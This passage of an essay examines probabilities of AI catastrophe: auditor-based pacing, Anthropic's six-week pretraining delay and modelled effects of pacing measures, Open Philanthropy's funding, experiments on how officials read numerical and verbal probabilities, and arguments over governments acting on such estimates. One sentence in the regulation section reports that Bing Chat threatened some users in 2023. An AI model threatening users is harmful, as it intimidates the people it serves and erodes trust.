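Outside auditors might not solve the problem. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises proposals to make a company halt development if auditors find its argument for a model's safety unconvincing. Westover, who writes for the AI Futures Project, thinks nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on "unprincipled judgements" while under heavy pressure to let development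 continue, and their approval could make dangerous work look respectable.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) accepts that contested judgements are unavoidable but still wants governments to have the power to block models, on the grounds that companies can't be relied on to weigh risks to the public accurately against their own benefits. Westover objects mainly to waiting for a model to fail an assessment before slowing down. The two positions are compatible, because a government could block models and also limit the pace of research.

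### Executives' probabilities and the decision to slow down

Some company leaders also state probabilities in public. Amodei has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, and Axios reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, has put the risk as high as 20%. Neither figure comes with a rule for what the company will do if the estimate changes.

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and more security for the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The quoted passage contains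 no probability of catastrophe. Two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave as its first reason for slowing down that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues against tying decisions to a single probability. Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but gives no probability at which the company would reach that belief, so outsiders can't tell how close it is.

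RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, explained how someone could consider the risk very high and still keep building AI. Suppose Anthropic puts the probability of a good outcome at 80% if it builds the most powerful systems first and 60% if a rival does. If it has an even chance of being first, staying in the race gives a 70% chance of a good outcome and leaving gives 60%. The argument depends on the difference between the two figures, so it would work just as well with 40% and 20%.

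The argument for staying fails if Anthropic's presence makes its rivals more reckless. If competition lowers the rival's figure from 60% to less than 40%, leaving becomes the better choice, even if Anthropic's own figure stays at 80%. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company accelerates the whole field. A board would need to know the size of that effect, which can't be worked out from a statement that the risk is 25%.

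A conditional forecast can be more useful to a company than an unconditional one. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026, wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without more robust alignment. He gave no percentage but named a condition the board could try to change.

Anthropic uses numerical thresholds when it proposes laws. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends rules for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the same threshold as in the EU. The rules would apply to companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. A company can look these quantities up in its own records, which it can't do with the chance of disaster.

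### What the six-week delay achieved

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A day later, Lifland reported that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Both descriptions can be right. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic delayed one training run and did not stop research, and the model assumes that its researchers keep improving algorithms and methods with the AI they already have. Under that assumption, the delay sets progress back by much less than six weeks.

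A calculation much cruder than the project's model shows how the effect can be so small. Suppose the new AI model would make research 6% faster than the existing one does. Working without it for 42 days would then lose about two and a half days of progress. If the new model would make research 20% faster, the loss would be about eight days. The loss in this calculation depends almost entirely on how much better the new model would be at research, which nobody can measure before training it.

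Forecasters have used the same modelling approach to compare the delay with other ways of slowing down. One is a waiting period before a company may use a new model for its own AI research. Amodei has proposed a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is experimenting with 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate this policy's effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes to making AI more capable.

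| Measure | Modelled delay | What it delays | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining, while research continues | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
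| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power from January 2027 | About a year | An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI | Larsen and Dean |

The ranking of these measures is more credible than the estimated number of days. When forecasters run a model with and without a delay, many errors about the arrival date affect both runs and largely cancel out. The difference between the two dates can therefore be more reliable than either date. The AI Futures Project had revised its dates considerably only three weeks earlier. Errors about how a delay affects research remain in the difference, and Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay.

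Lifland describes the estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait as highly uncertain medians of wide distributions. They also rest on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement of a model. The post's summary gives the two to three days without a range. The extra precision of Gould and Bostock's 126 days, compared with "about four months", comes from the model's arithmetic rather than from anything known about superintelligence. Their results don't independently confirm Lifland's, because Gould and Bostock used the same project's model.

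Anthropic announced the delay before these figures appeared, so they can't explain its decision. They are more useful for judging the delay's purpose. Six weeks may be enough to improve the security around a model's weights, but on these estimates it gives the rest of the world almost no extra time to prepare. Archimedes, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether the delay was a real pause, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the time on later stages of training.

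### Did Bio Anchors decide who got grants?

Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, paid for both Cotra's forecast and Carlsmith's estimate. In December 2025, Yudkowsky alleged in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that the two reports represented the beliefs "in control of funding", namely that AI was about thirty years away and that the chance of ruin was below 10%. He recalled staff telling him that his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), should expect the funder to judge its applications on roughly those premises.

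Yudkowsky asked for evidence against this. He wanted to know whether people who expected AI sooner, or thought it more dangerous, had controlled substantial amounts of money before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Showing that some staff had disagreed with the reports wouldn't be enough.

One respondent, who had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, accepted that thirty years and 10% were a fair summary of the funder's views in about 2020. But the respondent thought these views had made little difference to grants for technical research, because funders usually prefer to prepare for the cases they can most easily influence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI arrives within twenty years, and a grant would do twenty times as much good then as it would if AI came later. The early case contributes 0.1 × 20 = 2 to the grant's expected value, and the later cases contribute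 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A funder whose median estimate is thirty years should therefore still choose the grant for its effect in the early case.

Another respondent's impression was that most of the funder's spending on AI safety had targeted earlier arrival and higher risk than those two numbers suggest. The best evidence in this reply is a 2016 statement by Karnofsky, who put the chance of advanced AI before 2036 above 10% and said he would have given the subject a lower priority without that belief. This probability clearly affected the funder's plans, but it was the chance of early arrival rather than the median. Karnofsky wrote this four years before Bio Anchors appeared, so Cotra's model can't have been the original reason for the priority.

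These replies seriously weaken the claim that Open Philanthropy made grants as if AI were thirty years away. They do less to answer the broader complaint that a funder that thought ruin likely within fifteen years might have spent much more, or supported public warnings as well as research papers. The first respondent did not know how willing the funder was to pay for communications, and remembered few such projects that were ready for funding in 2020.

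Yudkowsky also suspected an indirect influence, in which researchers learned what the funder believed and adjusted their work to suit it. The first respondent recalled that staff had tried to prevent this, and that one had refused to answer a question about their beliefs because they didn't want grant recipients to copy their views. The respondent acknowledged that some communities deferred to Open Philanthropy a great deal, but attributed this more to its reputation for good thinking than to its money. If so, that reputation may have given the reports more authority outside the organisation than inside it.

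Concern about appearances may have affected MIRI's own funding. According to one commenter, the funder of a grant to MIRI wrote that any amount from $0.5 million to $1.5 million would have been defensible, and that it chose the lowest because of the signal this would send. If the commenter remembered correctly, this concern reduced the grant by up to $1 million, and no forecast of when AI would arrive would have changed that.

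Most of the evidence on both sides comes from people with a stake in the answer, who are recalling events from several years ago and already know how fast AI has progressed. The written reasons for individual grants would be better evidence, because they could show whether staff rejected any proposal for assuming that AI would arrive soon.

Bio Anchors also influenced people who rejected its date. Kokotajlo once called it the best thing written on when advanced AI would arrive, and argued for a much earlier date by changing Cotra's assumptions about how much computation AI would need. Yudkowsky replied that if the same framework can produce either 2030 or 2050, forecasters start with an intuition and then look for inputs to match it. That is a danger when nobody can measure the inputs, but Kokotajlo's changes were public, so a grant-maker could examine the reasons for each one before deciding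 which date to plan for.

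## Do numbers make decision makers more confident than they should be?

It is hard to tell from memories and public statements whether Bio Anchors changed particular grants. Experimenters have an easier task because they can give similar people the same information in different forms and compare their decisions.

If readers trust an estimate more than they should because it is a number, officials would be more willing to act on a percentage than on the same estimate in words. Readers would also keep trusting the number after learning how uncertain it is. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on subjects other than AI.

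### Officials who read numbers were no readier to act

American intelligence agencies have long preferred words to percentages. In a 2007 assessment, they wrote that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this concern with 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers around the rank of colonel.

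The officials read fictional plans, such as a raid to free hostages in Syria. Some, chosen at random, read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site and that soldiers were "very likely" to free them if they were there. Others read that the chances were 65% and 80%. All then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they supported the plan and how strongly they supported waiting for more information. Members of the public did the same exercise online.

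| Readers | Change in support for acting when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|
| 208 officials, three plans | −0.10 (could easily be chance) |
| Those of the 208 who read the middle version of the hostage raid | −0.92 |
| 199 other officials, who read only that version | −0.81 |
| 1,458 members of the public, three plans | −0.45 |

Numbers didn't raise average support in any of these groups, even when the odds were good. If readers gave percentages more weight than words, numbers should have raised support in those cases. Among the 199 officials, support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers, a difference of almost half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). People given numbers were slightly more confident in their decisions, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

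This is the most direct test of the claim that numbers embolden officials, and the result goes against it. But the result is only weak evidence that numbers make officials more cautious, because the 208 officials' support clearly dropped in only one version of one scenario. Their views of the other two plans, a drone strike and aid to a foreign army, hardly changed.

The two versions may also have conveyed different odds. The percentages came from dividing the scale from 0 to 100% evenly among seven phrases, so "unlikely" became 35%. But Friedman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people typically took "unlikely" to mean 16%, "likely" 69% and "very likely" 85%. On those readings, an official given the verbal version would see a 16% chance of harming civilians and a 59% chance of freeing the hostages (0.69 × 0.85). An official given the numerical version would see 35% and 52%. Some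 of the extra caution among officials given numbers could therefore be a sensible response to worse odds. The worse odds might also have hidden a small tendency for numbers to make officials less cautious.

Both versions included a warning that the analysts' judgements were subjective and their information incomplete. Members of the House of Lords who heard about "risks of 10% or so" got no such warning. The experiment shows that officials can handle numbers that come with a caveat, but it didn't test how they respond to numbers without one.

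### People who had to give numbers were too certain

Numbers did more harm when officials had to produce them. The same 208 officials estimated how likely each of 35 statements was to be true, for example that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Roughly half answered in percentages, and the rest chose from the seven phrases. Friedman and colleagues scored each answer by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the statement was true, 0 if it was false), so lower scores are better.

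This method penalizes false certainty heavily. Somebody who says 90% instead of 70% improves their score by 0.08 if the statement is true and worsens it by 0.32 if it is false. Saying 90% therefore improves their score on average only if such statements are true more than 80% of the time.

Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse on accuracy, on average, than those who used phrases. Their answers lay an average of 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 points for the phrases, and this extra certainty accounted for the difference. Part of the gap depends on how the researchers converted phrases into numbers. When they used the meanings that people usually give the phrases, the gap fell to 6%. Among the more accurate half of the officials, there was no significant gap.

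AI researchers also answer surveys in percentages, so false certainty may enter an estimate before anyone cites it. A researcher who would have called a catastrophe "very unlikely" might write 1%, while a colleague who would have called it "likely" might write 90%. Their answers would then exaggerate how far they disagree and look firmer than the beliefs behind them. This false precision can make the danger seem too small or too large.

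Training seems to help. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied the judgements of 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. A short lesson of this kind could persuade forecasters to be less certain in general, but nobody could check whether it had made their estimates of human extinction more accurate.

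### What readers do with a range

An analyst who worries about false precision can give a range as well as a central figure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested how this affects readers in four online experiments with 4,249 people in Britain. Participants read short texts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Some saw only a central figure, while others also saw a range or a sentence warning that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

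The table gives the combined results for the ranges and the explicit warnings, in standard deviations.

| What readers judged | Effect of adding a range | Effect of adding a warning in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number was | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| How far they trusted the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| How far they trusted its source | −0.03 (could be chance) | −0.21 |

In the first experiment, average trust in the number was 4.52 out of 7 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with a warning. People's prior opinions about immigration didn't change how they responded to uncertainty in migration figures. A fifth experiment, with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, produced a similar result for ranges. Readers who saw that unemployment was 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure slightly less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but trusted it about as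 much.

van der Bles and colleagues regard this as good news, because many scientists and journalists fear that admitting uncertainty will cost them the public's trust. That seems right for unemployment, which statisticians measure with large surveys. For a probability of AI catastrophe the same result is less welcome. If readers trusted the bare figure too much to begin with, a range that lowers their trust by 0.15 standard deviations leaves most of the borrowed authority in place.

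Readers also paid little attention to how wide a range was. In the second experiment, the widest range around the number of unemployed people was four times as wide as the narrowest (284,000 people compared with 71,000), yet readers who saw it didn't think the figure was significantly less certain. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that readers couldn't tell whether a range was wide or narrow without more context. Adding the word "estimated" didn't make readers think the number was more uncertain.

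A third experiment suggests that readers rely on the central figure when they have one. Participants read about a fall in unemployment. Those who saw both the central figure (116,000) and the range (17,000 to 215,000) trusted the numbers about as much as those who saw only the figure. Trust was about half a point lower, out of 7, among those who saw only the range. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction, with an interval from 0.49% to 10%. If officials read as these participants did, many will remember the 3% and give the interval little weight.

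These findings support the idea of borrowed authority only indirectly. The experiments measured how much people trusted a figure but had no standard for how much they should trust it. The figures also described the present or the past, and van der Bles and colleagues note that people may struggle more with uncertainty about the future.

### Readers misunderstand words too

Replacing percentages with words doesn't solve the problem, because readers may take the words to mean something the writer didn't intend. In 1961, American military planners privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. The written advice to President Kennedy called this "a fair chance", as Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount. The officer who wrote the phrase thought people would take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable.

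The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, tries to prevent such misunderstandings by defining its phrases. "Virtually certain", for example, means a probability above 99%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested how well this works with 25 groups of people in 24 countries and 17 languages.

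Only 27% of readers understood the IPCC's phrases for probability as intended, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. When the researchers added the numerical meanings, the share rose to 40%. Most people took the phrases for high and low probabilities to mean something less extreme. One of the researchers said that people's opinions influenced their interpretations.

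The choice of words accounts for some of this. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) compared official definitions of probability phrases with their own, which they based on evidence of what people take each phrase to mean. Readers understood the evidence-based definitions better than those of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council or British Defence Intelligence.

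If readers interpret Anthropic's "very low" the way they interpret the IPCC's phrases, they will think the risk is higher than the company meant. Readers who already trust the company may instead think it is lower than the company meant.

The results on words weaken the case for avoiding numbers, but they don't show that readers trust numbers the right amount. Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understood the experts' claims, while the worry about borrowed authority is about how much readers believe them. Someone can understand exactly what a forecaster means by 5% and still be badly wrong about how much evidence supports it.

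### Labels and colours in a risk matrix

Reading a risk matrix correctly is difficult even when the ratings are sound. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. Participants compared imaginary flood risks using the likelihood bands of the UK's risk register. In the second experiment, some saw levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times as great as the one before.

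On average, people with the ordinary labels answered 7.6 out of 18 comparison questions correctly, and people with the steeper labels answered 10.4. The improvement remained when the researchers excluded questions that people could answer by reading a label. Someone who takes the ordinary labels at face value will think level 4 is twice as likely as level 2, when it is 25 times as likely.

The format mattered much less than the labels. In the first experiment, a standard matrix had no statistically significant advantage over a short paragraph of text. Matrices did somewhat better in the second experiment, but each showed only one or two risks, while a real register has dozens.

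Even if the steeper labels improve comprehension, they may also make readers too confident in the ratings. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that a number like 625 could make a rough assessment look more precise than it is. They measured whether people understood the scale but not how firmly people believed the ratings, so they can't say how large this effect is.

There is more direct evidence that a matrix's appearance can change decisions. A leaflet by Cambridge University's Winton Centre, which studies how people understand evidence, describes experiments on coloured cells. When people chose which risk to reduce, they favoured changes that moved a risk into a cell of a different colour. Whoever drew the matrix chose where each colour ends, so participants were giving weight to a boundary that may mean nothing. People who were good with numbers were the most likely to do this, which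 suggests that skill with numbers doesn't prevent the effect.

### Policymakers and uncertain evidence

Most of these participants were members of the public, who might read estimates less carefully than policymakers do. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to compare policymakers, researchers, and people who run development programmes. Participants said what they expected a programme to achieve, then saw results from studies of such programmes.

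The policymakers began with higher expectations than the other groups and were more certain of them, although they said they knew less about the programmes. When participants saw the results, they changed their minds more after good news than after bad. They also paid relatively little attention to confidence intervals. Vivalt's *Variance neglect* is named after this habit (variance is a statistical measure of spread).

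A calculation shows why the interval should matter. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3. A study then finds a rise of 8 points. Under the usual rule for combining the two, the official should move towards the study's result by a fraction

w = 3² ÷ (3² + s²),

where s is the study's standard error, a measure of how imprecise its result is. If s is 1, the fraction is 0.9 and the new estimate is 7.4 points. If s is 6, the fraction is 0.2 and the new estimate is only 3.2 points. An official who ignores the interval will hold the same belief after either study.

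This is the best evidence that policymakers can treat a weak estimate much like a strong one. But it concerns ordinary development programmes and doesn't show whether the same people would have done better with a description in words. The policymakers were also more certain than the other groups before they saw any results, so the numbers in the studies can't be the only cause of their certainty.

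An estimate has to get legislators' attention before it can affect their beliefs. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States about AI (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some emails told a story, such as how police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered neutral information with a fact sheet. A comparison group received only basic information about the organisation behind the emails.

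The stories raised engagement by 30% over the comparison group, and expert information worked about equally well. Engagement meant clicking on the story or fact sheet, or signing up for or attending an online seminar. If 10 in 100 legislators would have engaged with the basic message, a 30% increase means 13. According to *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the researchers pre-registered the study, recording their plans in advance.

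This result counts against the idea that legislators are drawn to AI mainly by technical evidence. It is weak evidence about borrowed authority, because a click doesn't show what anyone believed and may have come from an assistant. The emails also didn't compare a probability of catastrophe with the same estimate in words.

Other research on what gets politicians' attention is mixed. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials on drug policy, which support using stories with legislators already active on the subject. But in a study by Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg, reported in PoliSciData's *Why Politicians Click*, elected and aspiring politicians showed most interest in statistics and public opinion. Those statistics described existing problems, and a politician who wants to know how many people are unemployed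 may have much less use for the estimated probability of an event that has never happened.

### From hostage raids to AI catastrophe

The experiments give some support to a narrow version of borrowed authority, in which people who have a number pay little attention to how uncertain it is. Van der Bles and colleagues found that the width of a range made little difference to members of the public, and Vivalt and Coville found that people who work on policy were relatively insensitive to confidence intervals. The experiments go against the simplest version, in which a percentage makes officials rush to act.

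Both findings are less certain for unprecedented events. The military officials read about a raid whose chance of success was estimated partly from the soldiers' track record, and nearly all the probabilities in that story were between 35% and 80%. Estimates of extinction from AI are often below 10%. The form of an estimate may matter most when probabilities are small. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, college graduates gave answers almost a million times lower when they read examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X".

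A range around an estimate of AI catastrophe also means something different from a range around an unemployment figure. The unemployment range comes from a known sampling method, so statisticians can calculate how often such ranges contain the true value. A range of expert opinions about extinction shows how far those experts disagree, and the truth could easily lie outside it. Readers who overlook the width of the unemployment range may make a small mistake, but those who overlook the spread of expert opinions may miss most of what is known about the estimate's quality.

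Officials may instead distrust an estimate of extinction risk because it sounds unlike ordinary statistics, and so give it less weight than it deserves. Lord Markham accepted that a 10% risk was significant and still opposed a one-sided moratorium, so he does not seem to have been overawed by the percentage.

An experiment could directly measure how much unearned authority an AI risk estimate gains when it is given as a number without its source. Officials would read that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and say how much they would rely on the figure when setting a budget. They would then learn that it is the median opinion of the researchers who chose to answer a survey, and answer again. Any drop in their reliance would be the measure of unearned authority. Another group would start with "unlikely" instead of 5%, to test whether the drop is smaller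 with a word.

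## Should governments act on probabilities of AI catastrophe?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that no existing estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI is good enough for governments to act on. They don't mind such forecasts as academic work or as a private guide for companies. They object to governments relying on them because a government that limits people's freedom has to justify doing so. If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on the number without asking for evidence, and they think forecasts about AI deserve the same treatment.

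### Where a justified probability could come from

Most estimates of risk come from counting past cases. A car insurer, for example, looks at accidents among similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a different choice of similar drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction caused by AI, forecasters have tried several reference classes, including animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps anyone judge the main unknowns, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

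Even when it is a personal belief, a probability of AI extinction depends on how the event is classified. Cosmos Institute cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that anyone giving a probability to a one-off event must first decide what kind of event it is. Someone who sees AI extinction as a case of new technology going wrong will probably give a lower figure than someone who sees it as the arrival of a more intelligent species.

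A forecaster without past cases could still estimate a probability from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids. They can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and they use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable theory for AI. Models based on the brain's computation rest on much weaker assumptions than the physics of impacts, and they don't address loss of control.

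The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read on the organisers' chart. The participants' written reasons included speculation that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's.

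### How many forecasts would expose a bad forecaster?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic track record would be long enough to justify relying on an estimate the forecaster can't explain. In their thought experiment, the true chances of many events are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Forecasters F and G both know all of these chances, but G never gives a probability below 1%, so G would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold.

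Two common scores for forecasts are the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and the Brier score, the squared error that Friedman and colleagues used to grade national security officials. If e is G's minimum (here 0.01), F and G differ only on events whose true chance is below e, which make up a fraction e of all events. On those events, F's average advantage is roughly e under the logarithmic score and e² under the Brier score, so across all events it is roughly e² and e³ respectively.

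Luck also affects both forecasters' average scores. After N forecasts, the random error in each average is about √(0.1/N). F's advantage is detectable only if this error is smaller than e² or e³, so the number of forecasts needed grows as 1/e⁴ or 1/e⁶.

| G's minimum | Forecasts needed, logarithmic score | Forecasts needed, Brier score | Either score, if F and G forecast the same events |
|---|---|---|---|
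| 1% | about 10^8 | about 10^12 | about 10^5 |
| 0.1% | about 10^12 | about 10^18 | about 10^7 |

The numbers in the last column are much smaller because Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G forecast different sets of events, so most of the random error comes from one forecaster getting luckier events than the other. If both forecast the same events, their scores are identical wherever the true chance is 1% or more, and most of the error disappears. If every event had a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 forecasts would be enough, because G's figures would imply ten events and only about five would happen.

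Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore too pessimistic when they call this kind of exaggeration undetectable. Their conclusion about AI is better supported than the calculation, because forecasters with a good record on 1,000 rare storms or bank failures might still be poor at forecasting human extinction. Also, only 38 questions from the 2022 tournament have answers so far, and most of those are not about rare events.

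Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring rules also push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. A forecaster who is unsure of the true chance does best by reporting the average of the possibilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she sees nine chances in ten that the risk is 0.01% and one chance in ten that it is 10%. Her best answer is about 1%, although she thinks 0.01% is far more likely. They treat this as a source of inflated estimates. But if her beliefs are reasonable, 1% is the right figure for an official working out the expected harm, for the same reason that the ordinary average was the right one to take from Bates's simulations.

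### Who has to prove what

Forecasters may also underestimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in a footnote but leave it out of their discussion, because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. They write that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A ban on publishing the weights of powerful AI models, for example, would hinder researchers and small companies who may never have believed in the danger. If they are told only that experts feel there is a 5% chance of extinction, they have no reasoning to examine.

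This is a moral argument, and it would still apply if the 5% were correct. Its weakness is that people who live near a chemical plant can also reasonably reject the belief that the plant is harmless, and a government that lets it open imposes a risk on them because of that belief. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have to hold that restricting someone needs a stronger justification than exposing someone else to danger. Many liberals would agree, but others would say that it depends on how large the danger is, which requires estimating its probability.

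The argument is also much stronger against some kinds of regulation than others. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that a lack of evidence is a reason to pass process regulation, because AI companies hold much of the evidence. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong.

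Casper and colleagues also warn that demanding evidence can be a way to delay action. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". A good safety record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Even if every launch had a 28% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty, so that record could not show that the shuttle was safe.

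### Uncertainty in both directions

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses the term "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the mistake of treating an unreliable forecast as a reason to expect nothing unusual. Bio Anchors was one such forecast, and it predicted too late a date for advanced AI. Alexander recommends updating slightly on unreliable forecasts, which can turn near-total uncertainty into partial uncertainty.

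Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit this fallacy in its plain form, since they never infer that AI is safe. They also agree with much of Alexander's defence of giving probabilities to unique events. But they say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader of their essay asked how they could know that if the risk can't be estimated. Anyone who says that a policy makes extinction more likely is comparing its probability with and without the policy, even if they don't state either number.

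Defenders of forecasting add that an official who does nothing is also relying on an estimate, and that a number makes the estimate easier to check. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. He also gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that blacks out the whole country for a day, and says that such an attack would raise his estimate to one in a thousand. These beliefs are inconsistent, because the blackout scenario alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times his overall estimate. The mistake would have been harder to find if he had only called the risk "negligible" and the blackout "alarming".

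Numbers also let people see how a forecast changes over time. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. Their forecast reached 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, when some commentators were still ruling out an invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. The Metaculus users were more accountable than extinction forecasters are, because everyone could see within months whether they had been right.

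Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts about AI milestones, provided the milestone is well defined and matters. They agreed with a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of machines matching human intelligence by 2040, because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams. That definition is also why they thought the forecast meant little for policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that officials gain much clarity from a p(doom), an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for people whose estimates are about a thousand times lower.

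### A precedent from climate economics

Economists have had a similar argument about climate change. The US government has weighed the benefits of regulations using a social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the harm from each extra tonne of carbon dioxide. It took the figure from models that connect emissions to warming and warming to lost economic output. In 2013 Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called such models "close to useless" for analysing policy. Modellers had almost no theory or data on the damage from large rises in temperature, so they had more or less invented the equations for it. Pindyck's complaint, like the one about borrowed authority, was that the results created a false impression of knowledge and precision.

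The discount rate had a particularly large effect on the estimate. In 2010 the government put the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $5, $21 or $35, depending on whether it discounted future losses by 5%, 3% or 2.5% a year.

Defenders of the models answered that regulators can't avoid putting some value on emissions, and that a model at least lets others see where the value came from. A US appeals court had already accepted the first point in 2007. The agency that sets fuel economy standards had counted no benefit from lower carbon emissions, arguing that estimates of the benefit varied too widely, and the court replied that the value was "certainly not zero".

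Pindyck also wanted governments to act before better models were available, starting with a carbon tax even though nobody knew the right rate. Later he asked experts how likely climate change was to cause extreme economic losses, and calculated a social cost of carbon from their answers. When he removed outliers and kept only the most confident experts, he got $80 to $100 a tonne, well above the government's figures. Although he had criticised the models for false precision, his own estimate relied on elicited probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the weakest kind of estimate.

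The precedent supports the view that ignoring an uncertain harm amounts to valuing it at zero. It is less helpful on whether AI poses an appreciable risk of extinction, since the court had good evidence that emissions do some harm. A carbon tax also requires someone to choose a rate, whereas California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act can operate without anyone choosing a probability of extinction.

### Catastrophe under which policy?

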